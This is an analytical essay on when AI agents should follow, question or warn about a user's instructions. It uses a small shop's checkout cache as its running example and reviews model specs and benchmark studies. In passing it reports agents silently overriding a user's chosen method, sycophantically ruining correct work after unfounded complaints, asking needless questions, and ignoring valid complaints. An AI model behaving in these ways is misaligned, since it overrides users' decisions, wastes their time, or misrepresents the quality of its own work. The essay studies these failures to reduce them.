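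Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's argument that a model fails in cases its users did not foresee if it follows instructions only literally, but that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how the user would react to a consequence they have overlooked, and to mention it where appropriate. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

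The model should therefore warn the shop owner about overselling and then do what she decides. If her request has two meanings, the model should cover both if it can and otherwise ask which she meant. It should also check with her if it expects that she wouldn't stand by the request on reflection. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) presented the new Spec as a move from following instructions literally to understanding them. That is partly right, but OpenAI wants models to respect the letter of instructions as well as the spirit.

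Earlier versions show how hard this is to write down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) illustrates a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask questions "as appropriate". But under the same version, the assistant need not follow any instruction "suspected to be mistaken" and should typically ignore it. Read on its own, that comes close to permitting a silent override, since a one-day cache at a checkout certainly looks like a mistake. OpenAI probably had slips of wording in mind, and the 2026 passage is much clearer.

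OpenAI also ranks its rules by what can override them. Nobody can override a root rule, a user can override a user-level rule by saying so, and context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec classed the rules on pointing out possible misalignments and asking clarifying questions as guidelines, but put the rule against sycophancy at user level. An assistant could therefore skip a clarifying question because the user was evidently in a hurry, but the hurry would not justify flattery.

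OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles for agents, added in September 2025. The first compares the agent to a consultant, who may do only what the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The second is that the agent should prefer reversible steps and tell the user about irreversible ones. The October 2026 version moved the second from root to user level, so a user can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

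In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave and why. Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to the goal behind them. Claude should act like a conscientious professional who speaks up when a plan looks mistaken and then respects the client's decision. If Claude declines part of a job, it may suggest another way to reach the goal but should not pursue it unasked. Waiting for an answer can delay a long job, so Claude should look for ways to keep working while a question is open, or make its choices visible and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

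Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but the difference hardly matters for the shop owner's cache. Both companies want the agent to tell her about the overselling and leave the choice to her, and both rule out a silent override. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's value of honesty as including truthfulness about what the model does.

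Neither company gives a threshold for when to stop and ask, so the model has to decide. The documents also don't show what models actually do. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The customer-service agents that recognised a bad idea but never told the customer failed by either company's standard.

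### Why follow a method that looks wrong?

The main argument for complying after a warning is that the user may know something the agent doesn't. People often leave out their reasons because the reasons seem obvious or explaining them takes longer than giving the order.

Suppose another company runs the warehouse and has told the shop owner by phone that, from Monday, she can download the stock list only once a night. Nothing in the code records this. She knows that a one-day cache is the only way to keep the checkout running, and she keeps a few spare lamps at home in case orders exceed the stock. If the agent openly deviates and speeds up the live lookup instead, the checkout will work better until Monday and then break. If the agent warns her first, she can reply "I know, go ahead" and lose only half a minute.

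It is also her shop. She will answer any complaints and pay any refunds, and people who bear the consequences of a mistake have a strong claim to decide whether to risk it. Owners often run their businesses in ways an adviser would think foolish, and sometimes the adviser is wrong.

But the customer who buys the third lamp also loses something, even if it is only a week, and never agreed to the risk. When the agent adds payment retries that charge people twice, those people bear most of the immediate loss. The argument that users are entitled to make their own mistakes gets weaker as more of the harm falls on others.

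Deference also limits the damage from the agent's own mistakes. In the large study of coding sessions, 27% of breakdowns involved an agent misreading what the developer wanted. An agent that replaces the developer's method whenever it thinks it understands the goal will turn some of those misreadings into changes the developer didn't ask for.

The argument for serving the goal is that the owner asked for a fast checkout that sells only what she has, and the cache was just her guess at how to get one. So an agent that builds the cache knowing it will oversell follows her guess without giving her the checkout she asked for. Liu and colleagues take this position, treating instructions as evidence of what the user needs.

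Warnings can also fail. Many developers approve an agent's actions without looking closely, and a beginner may read a warning carefully and still be unable to judge it. If the agent uses the requested method and mentions overselling only near the end of a positive report, the owner may miss the warning and first learn of the problem from a customer.

### Three versions of the shop

In the original example, the owner's requirement conflicts with the method she specified, so respecting her instructions doesn't require building the cache. The agent would break one of these instructions whether it cached the checkout or silently dropped the cache. Only she can say which she would rather give up, so the agent should ask before it changes the checkout.

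Suppose instead that she sent only the sentence about caching. The agent now has to infer that the shop must not oversell, which is a good inference for a lamp shop but a bad one for a shop that prints posters to order. The agent can defensibly build the cache and put the warning in the first line of its reply, provided she is likely to read it soon and the cache is easy to remove.

In the version with the nightly download, the owner has a good reason that she hasn't mentioned. Asking and warning both lead her to explain it. If the agent deviates and tells her so, she can also object, but she has to argue for her own plan, and the checkout stops working if she doesn't read the message before Monday.

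Once she replies that she knows about the overselling and wants the cache anyway, the argument for serving the goal is much weaker. She may have a reason, or her goal may be looser than she first wrote, and the agent doesn't need to find out which. It should build the cache, perhaps with the refresh interval in a setting she can change, and not repeat the warning in every later message. Her consent isn't enough if the method would seriously harm her customers, but a few refunds for lamps are hardly serious harm.

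If she can't reply for a while, the agent can still do part of the work without guessing. It can cache the stock count on the product pages, where an old figure does little harm, leave the checkout unchanged, and tell her what she still needs to decide.

### What a question has to save

An agent that asked about every doubt would be useless, so it has to weigh the cost of a question against the loss that the answer might prevent. Let p be the probability that the agent's reading of the request is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Let c be the cost of the question, and q the chance that the answer settles the matter. If the agent simply goes ahead, the expected cost is

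$$(1-p)L$$

If it asks, the user pays c in every case. When the answer doesn't settle the matter, the agent falls back on its original reading, with the original risk:

$$c + (1-q)(1-p)L$$

Asking is cheaper when

$$q(1-p)L > c$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the agent thinks the owner would accept some overselling in exchange for speed, and there is a 70% chance that it's right. If it's wrong, she will spend 60 minutes on apologies and refunds. A question would take five minutes of her time, including the interruption, and has a 90% chance of settling the matter. On average, she would lose 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes if the agent guesses and 5 + 0.1 × 18 = 6.8 minutes if it asks. If a wrong guess would take her only ten minutes to fix, the averages fall to 3 minutes for guessing and 5.3 for asking, so the agent should proceed without asking.

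The same condition gives the confidence the agent needs before it can skip the question:

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{qL}$$

With 60 minutes at stake, an agent should ask unless it is more than 91% sure of its reading of the request. With ten minutes at stake, the threshold drops to 44%. If the request has only two possible readings, the likelier one has a probability of at least 50%, so asking is never worthwhile in the ten-minute case.

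Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this kind of reasoning to software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and went ahead with the calendar if it was high. Horvitz set the boundaries by comparing the expected value of each choice, so they moved as mistakes became more harmful or interruptions more disruptive. LookOut could also learn how long a user took to read messages of different lengths, so that it didn't interrupt too early. Doing nothing was usually safe, however, because LookOut's users had not asked for anything, unlike the shop owner, who is waiting for a checkout.

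### Warnings and deletions

A warning that doesn't stop the work is often a good compromise. Suppose it takes w minutes to read, and the owner has a chance r of noticing the problem in time to put it right at a lower cost K. Going ahead with a warning then has an expected cost of

$$w + (1-p)\,[\,rK + (1-r)L\,]$$

Suppose the warning takes one minute to read and the user catches the problem 80% of the time. In one case, fixing the problem takes ten minutes, while missing it would waste 60. In another, fixing it takes five minutes, while missing it would waste ten.

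| What the agent does | Expected cost if an uncaught error costs 60 minutes | Expected cost if an uncaught error costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead silently | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Goes ahead with a warning | 7 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Asks first | 6.8 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

With these numbers, warning is nearly as good as asking when the stakes are high, and slightly better than proceeding silently when they are low. But this depends on the user reading carefully. If she catches the problem only 30% of the time, the expected time lost with a warning in the 60-minute case rises from 7 to 14.5 minutes.

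The calculation changes if the agent can't undo the action. Suppose the owner tells it to delete the old order table, and there are two tables she might mean. If it deletes the wrong one, she will need 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, to rebuild her records from bank statements. Even if the agent is 98% sure, guessing has an expected loss of 60 minutes, against 11 for asking. It would have to be more than 99.8% sure for guessing to have the smaller expected loss. A warning after the deletion saves no time in this calculation.

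If her answer is unclear, the agent should leave both tables alone and not fall back on its guess, as the formula assumes. Making a copy first may also be better than asking. If she could restore the copy in ten minutes, the expected time lost to a wrong guess falls to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 minutes. OpenAI's preference for reversible steps is partly a way to make questions unnecessary.

All this depends on the agent's estimates, and p is the hardest to estimate. If the agent puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is really 70%, it will expect a question to save only 2.7 minutes and won't ask, even in the 60-minute case. An agent that accepts bad advice as fact behaves as though p were close to 1. Agents don't seem to weigh L reliably either, since in UnderSpecBench they acted about as often on shared or production systems as on contained ones.

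The value of q depends on what the user knows. If the owner has never heard that most timed-out payments go through, a question about how to retry them might have a 10% chance of settling the matter. The expected time lost by asking would then be 5 + 0.9 × 18 = 21.2 minutes, which is worse than guessing, so the agent should read the logs first.

The time lost by asking, c, depends on when the question arises. If she is halfway through an hour-long meeting and each minute of waiting counts as much as a minute of her own time, c might be 35 minutes, and stopping to ask would be a bad choice even with 60 minutes at stake. An agent with other work to do can avoid most of that loss by posting the question and continuing with the other work.

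### When the answer comes too late

The formula also treats an answer as equally useful whenever it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested this assumption with 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, SWE-Bench Pro and TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work on a simulated company's systems. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only.

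The agents in this experiment could not ask questions. Instead, the experimenters inserted the missing information as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the same model had needed with a complete instruction. In other runs, the agent had the full instruction from the start or never received the missing part.

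In this study, a missing goal means the agent lacks exact details of what to deliver, such as the format. A missing input means it lacks the location of the data. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Full instruction | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
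| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped nearly as much as a complete instruction if it came 10% of the way through the task, but didn't help at all by 70%. These tasks take 6 to 20 steps, so 10% means after the first or second step. In one task, the user wants data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". Without further information, the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs, when the user wanted CSV, which spreadsheets open directly. An answer at 10% prevented this mistake. When the answer came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, and by 90% all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

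Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful for longer than answers about the goal, up to about the halfway point of a task, because agents can find some of the information themselves, for example by searching a database for the table that holds the customer records. This is plausible, but the MCP-Atlas results hardly support it. An answer about the goal given 30% of the way through the task still recovered a quarter of the performance lost to the missing information, while an answer about the input recovered only about an eighth. On SWE-Bench Pro, both kinds of answer recovered more than half of the loss even at 90%. The length and type of the task seem to matter at least as much as what is missing. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence, because the agents succeeded in no more than 29% of cases even with full instructions.

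To explain why answers lose value, the paper uses the idea of commitment. If C(t) is the share of the agent's work at time t that already depends on the missing information, then

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

where V(t) is the value of an answer at that time. In the shop example with 60 minutes at stake, a question at the start saves an expected 16.2 minutes and costs five. If its value fell in proportion to the commitment, it would stop paying once about 69% of the work depended on the agent's guess.

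An answer can even do harm if the agent tries to fit it into work it has already done. In one office task, the agent had to prepare a budget report but didn't know that the figures should be in thousands. When agents learned this halfway through, they tried to rescale what they had written and sometimes introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting. Some of their reports scored lower than those by agents who were never told.

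The results don't support the further claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. The strongest evidence for it is from MCP-Atlas, where success was 25% with an answer about inputs given 90% of the way through the task and 33% with no answer, a difference of only two or three cases out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and restrictions all did better than no answer. A user who remembers a missing detail late in the job should usually still mention it.

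Late answers waste work. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got an answer 10% of the way through a run had already taken 0.7 steps that a fully informed agent would not have taken, compared with 10.4 when the answer came at 90%. Gulati and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the waste, because an agent may learn something useful while it explores.

The experimenters inserted correct answers, so the agent never had to notice missing information or interrupt a person to ask for it. The experiment therefore measures the most an answer could be worth at each point, and a real question would be worth less.

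In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could decide when to ask, and the prompt told them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is an odd label because every task was missing something, though some of the gaps were harmless. It isn't clear that earlier questions about goals would have helped. By the MCP-Atlas results, the two models that asked did so far too late, but these sessions used office tasks, on which the main experiment found no reliable effect of timing for goals.

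## Can prompts, tools or training make agents ask and warn better?

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest remedy, but its results are uneven. XYEval's general warning about bad advice helped on some benchmarks but made no difference for one model on software bugs. The "flawed" answer option made most models reject impossible problems, but sometimes they solved fewer valid ones. Plan mode didn't help agents find hidden requirements. Other remedies change the harness, the way an agent chooses its questions, or the model itself.

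### A tool for asking, and a second agent to decide when

An agent needs a way to reach the user, and Trinh and colleagues point out that popular products already provide one. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. But on HiL-Bench, the two GPT models failed in much the same way with a question tool as without one, because they seldom detected that any information was missing.

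In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents. One writes the code, and the other reviews what the first is about to do and calls for a question if the instruction leaves something out. They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, on a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete reports. The pair resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The pair asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

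### Questions that would change the program

The second agent still relies on a model to judge whether a gap matters. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of that judgment with an experiment. The method writes programs for two possible answers to a question and runs them to see whether the answer makes any difference.

Suppose the shop owner asks for a program that takes a list of items with their stock counts and returns the names of those with fewer than three left. CONTRA works through four steps.

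1. The model proposes as many questions as it can and merges duplicates, stopping when two rounds in a row add nothing new. Say it arrives at four. Should an item with exactly three left be on the list? Should the code have comments? Should sold-out items be on the list? Should the program round fractional stock, such as 2.5 metres of cable, down to a whole number first? The model also writes two plausible answers to each.
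2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's behaviour, such as the one about comments. It also drops questions that the request already answers, but only if it can quote the answer. Here "fewer than three" settles the question about exactly three.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. A result counts only if two of the three programs agree on it, so that one buggy program can't create a difference. Given a lamp with a count of zero, one group lists the lamp and the other doesn't, so the question about sold-out items stays. Rounding down never moves a number from one side of three to the other, so all six programs return the same list and the rounding question goes.
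4. The agent asks one of the surviving questions, reads the answer, and decides whether any of the others still needs asking.

The same example shows a weakness in CONTRA, which discards the rounding question before the owner's reply makes it matter. If the owner replies that sold-out items should be left off the list, half a metre of cable disappears from it when the program rounds the amount down to zero, and stays on it otherwise.

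Fang and colleagues compared the method with three others on ClarifyCodeBench's 419 incomplete problems and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per problem. ClarifyGPT, an older method, writes several programs from the same request and asks a question when their outputs differ. The table averages the results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Missing details asked about (recall) | Questions that found a missing detail (precision) | F1 |
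|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19.3% | 41.6% | 25.3% |
| Edwards and Schuster's second agent | 23.6% | 33.0% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% | 41.2% |

The second agent, which helped a lot on real software projects, was barely better than a prompt here. Perhaps a separate reviewer helps more when a large project distracts the coding agent.

Dividing recall by precision gives roughly the number of questions asked per missing detail, which shows how many extra questions each gain required. With GPT-5.5, the prompt alone led to 0.25 questions per missing detail and found 15% of the details. Adding the second agent more than doubled the number of questions and raised the share of details found to 20%. CONTRA asked nearly three times as many questions as the prompt alone and found 37%. With GPT-5-mini, ClarifyGPT found slightly more details than CONTRA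 but asked almost three times as many questions.

CONTRA also uses a lot of computing, since every question that reaches the third step requires six programs. That step may not be the most valuable part. Removing it lowered GPT-5-mini's precision from 36.2% to 28.0% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, so the step also discards some good questions. The check for questions the request already answers takes much less computing, yet removing it lowered precision further, to 26.5%.

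These scores measure the questions, not whether the final program was correct, and each problem is short enough to solve six times. Fang and colleagues have released CONTRA as a plugin for Claude Code, but making six trial versions would be unsuitable for a change to a live database.

### Rewarding the right questions

Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward, so the result depends on what the reward measures.

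Trinh and colleagues built their reward from the two parts of Ask-F1. The agent gets 0.3 for each question about one of the planted gaps and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one. At the end, it also gets the share of the gaps it has uncovered. In a task with five gaps, an agent that asks four good questions and one useless one gets 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. An agent that needs 50 questions to find the same four gaps gets 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, and one that never asks gets zero.

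Two versions of the open model Qwen3 32B were trained, one for database work and one for software work, using 120 training tasks and 30 separate test tasks in each domain. Recall, precision and the share of solved tasks all rose. Each version also asked better questions in the domain it wasn't trained on, though the gains were smaller.

Trinh and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that the model learned to recognise when it can't resolve a doubt alone. That is plausible, because a model that had merely learned to ask more often would have lost precision. But the same simulated user answers in both domains and rejects questions that are too broad, so some of what transferred may be skill at wording questions for that user.

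The reward for asking is also generous. In a task with four gaps, a question about a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, so asking raises the expected reward once the chance of finding a new gap exceeds about 15%. That suits a benchmark in which every task has gaps, but a model trained this way might ask too much when the instructions are complete. The experiment didn't test this because it included no complete instructions.

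Another reward measures how much an answer teaches the agent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, compute

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\bigr]$$

where x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and G the user's true goal written out in words. P is the probability the model gives that text, and L is the length of the text in tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

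Say the shop owner writes "email me when an item runs low", and by "low" she means two left. The agent gives "two" a probability of 20%, "five" 30% and "ten" 50%. It asks how fast she can restock, and she says overnight. The agent thinks 80% of owners who mean two would say that, 40% of those who mean five and 10% of those who mean ten. Multiplying each probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.16, 0.12 and 0.05, which sum to 0.33. The new probability of "two" is 0.16/0.33, or 48.5%. If we treat the goal as a single token, the reward is ln(0.485/0.20), about 0.89. If the agent had asked how many count as low, and her answer had raised the probability to 95%, the reward would have been 1.56. Not asking earns zero, and an exchange that leaves the agent less sure of the right answer earns a negative reward.

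Deng and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to run alongside a customer-service agent and decide after each tool call whether to ask the customer something. They trained it on shop tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and tested it on other shop tasks and on airline tasks. The agent in this table is Qwen3-8B.

| Who asks the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
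|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15.4% | 0 |
| The small model before training | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| The small model, rewarded when another model liked its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| The small model, rewarded for information gained | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the customer's full request | 18.0% | 0 |

A gain of 2.4 points on 165 tasks could easily be chance, but the trained model also helped each of the four other agents it was paired with, and the average over all five rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The drop in the number of questions is just as useful, because before training the small model interrupted the customer about four times per task without any benefit. The third row is a warning to developers, because questions that looked good to a judge led to worse results than asking none.

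A clarifying question helps only if the user can answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that models often ask people who report bugs for things they are unlikely to know, such as the internal state of a program's cache manager. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, by rewarding questions that were both relevant to the fix and answerable. A coding agent fixed 36.8% of bugs whether it received answers to CLARITI's questions or to GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per bug report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The study counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, though a real reporter may know more or less than they wrote down.

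### Does the answer improve the result?

An answer can tell the agent a lot about the user without helping with the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive would settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer would not, even though the answer would tell the agent something about them.

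CLEAT therefore measures what a question adds to the result. At a given point in a conversation, the training program plays out the rest of the task five times with the same simulated user. In two of the runs the agent carries on as it likes, in two it first asks a promising question, and in one it first asks a different question. The value of a question z is

$$\hat{g}(z) = \bar{U}_{\text{ask } z} - \bar{U}_{\text{carry on}}$$

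where each Ū is the average score of those runs. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, the question gets no credit for the success. These scores train the agent and also a small controller that predicts the value of a question in advance. In use, the controller makes the agent ask whenever it predicts a value above zero. Because a better agent may need less help or make better use of an answer, the controller keeps learning while the agent does.

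The table shows what this did for Qwen3-4B.

| Measure | Before training | With CLEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whether to ask (IN3) | 65.7% | 84.0% |
| Missing details recovered, weighted by importance (IN3) | 54.3% | 67.6% |
| Travel-planning score (UserGym) | 26.7% | 63.7% |
| Airline tasks solved (τ²-bench) | 23.8% | 35.0% |
| Correct answers when information is missing (AskBench) | 38.7% | 48.4% |
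| Correct answers when the request has a false premise (AskBench) | 57.2% | 61.3% |

CLEAT beat all 13 other methods in the main comparison on each of these measures, including Deng and colleagues' reward. In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues kept the rest of CLEAT but used information gain to choose which questions to try in training. Success on the airline tasks fell to 23.3%, compared with 26.7% when nothing guided the choice, possibly because informative questions use up turns the agent needs for the work.

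IN3 contains both vague and complete instructions, so it can show whether the agent has learned when to ask or only to ask more. With CLEAT, the agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 84.0% of all instructions, up from 66% before training. Its accuracy on the complete instructions must therefore have been below 84.0%, which means it asked needless questions about more than 16% of them, often enough for a user who writes careful instructions to notice.

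The training did little to discourage the agent from asking questions, because CLEAT penalizes them only if the benchmark specifies a penalty. A developer could add a penalty for interrupting the user to the same calculation, and the controller would then ask only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeded that penalty. The trained model is also small, and stronger models that already do better without training may gain less.

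### Standing by work that is correct

In experiments by Mao and colleagues, many agents ruined correct work when a user wrongly blamed it, and asking better questions doesn't prevent this. An agent told to stand firm may dismiss real faults too. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tries to avoid this by having the agent write down what it has checked before it reads the user's next message.

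The record is private and lists the agent's main claims, each with its evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the shop it might contain "checkout refuses to sell a third lamp when two are in stock; test passed; 0.95" and "low stock means five or fewer; guess; 0.4". If the owner then writes "this is wrong, redo it", the agent keeps the checkout as it is and asks what went wrong. If she reports that the shop sold a lamp it didn't have, the agent tests that case and changes the code only if the test fails. If she objects to the number five, the agent changes it.

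Bui tested five Gemini models. In one experiment, the models reviewed finished reports and calculations after a user complained about them. The complaint was unfounded for 75 of these drafts and justified for 25.

| When the agent wrote its record | Correct drafts it spoiled | Flawed drafts it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| After reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
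| Before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The second and third rows use the same record and rules, so the timing matters. An agent that has already read a complaint seems to let the complaint affect how it judges its earlier checks.

A general instruction to stand firm worked badly when the user was right. In one set of coding sessions, a simulated user sent Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly valid bug reports while the code was still unfinished. An agent told to stand firm unless it saw new evidence left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports. The agent that kept a record acted on all 11, but the ordinary agent also acted on all 14 that it received, and these two agents finished the same share of tasks. In these sessions, keeping a record avoided the harm caused by the instruction to stand firm but showed no advantage over the ordinary agent.

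The record can also cause that harm. In another experiment, the agent submitted a finished patch and then received a complaint about one requirement. A hidden test showed whether the complaint was valid. With the record, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored 10 of 26 valid complaints, compared with 4 of 24 without it, and the other three models also ignored a larger share. Three of the four still finished more tasks because they spoiled less correct work. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished 26.4% of tasks with the record, up from 13.5% without it. But Bui's claim that the method protects verified work without ignoring real mistakes is too strong.

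The method also did poorly when mistaken and valid complaints arrived mid-task. For this test, Bui used a lighter version in which the agent writes the record only if it is less than 90% sure of its work. With 3.8 Flash, the agent fixed 74% of the real bugs instead of 52%. But all four models finished fewer tasks with the method than without it, by 5 to 20 points, though the test had only 20 tasks. Bui suggests that an early record can commit an agent to a draft it hasn't tested, so the method seems best suited to work that has already passed its tests.

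Clarifying questions make more work for the user. Someone who writes "it's wrong" and is asked "which case failed?" has to go and find out. That is usually a fair request, but a customer-service chatbot that asked for this kind of detail every time would be very frustrating.

### Wrong methods and real people

Most of these remedies help an agent get a missing detail from the user. The shop owner's cache is a different problem, because her instruction is complete but her method is bad. Under HiL-Bench's scoring, asking whether she accepts some overselling would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1, because the question doesn't match a planted gap. A plain warning would earn nothing, so training on that reward alone would give an agent no incentive to warn her.

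These methods don't cover the payment retries either, because the user doesn't know what the agent needs to find out. Reading the request logs would move the agent's beliefs towards the true goal, just as an answer does. A reward for information gained could in principle cover reading logs too, but Deng and colleagues reward only questions.

CLEAT comes closest to testing what agents do when a user asks for a wrong method, because it uses AskBench's requests with false premises. One request asks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order and wrongly states that the order depends on word length. The agent trained with CLEAT challenged the rule and chose the right phrase. Agents trained with two other methods also asked questions, but they did not challenge the rule, and they answered wrongly. Even with CLEAT, the agent cleared up every false premise in only 51.5% of such requests,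 up from 41.0%. A quiz question is also much easier to check than a plan for a checkout.

Almost none of these experiments involve real people. *Curiosity by Design* is an exception. Its participants strongly preferred questions from a model trained to clarify programming requests to those from a model that was only prompted, but they only rated the questions. CLEAT could hardly use real people in training, because it has to continue a conversation five times from the same point, each time with a user who doesn't remember the other runs.

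The simulated users in these studies also don't get tired of questions, and they answer from a goal fixed in advance. Zheng and colleagues found that people who have answered questions check the result less, an effect that a training method would miss if it counted only solved tasks and questions asked.
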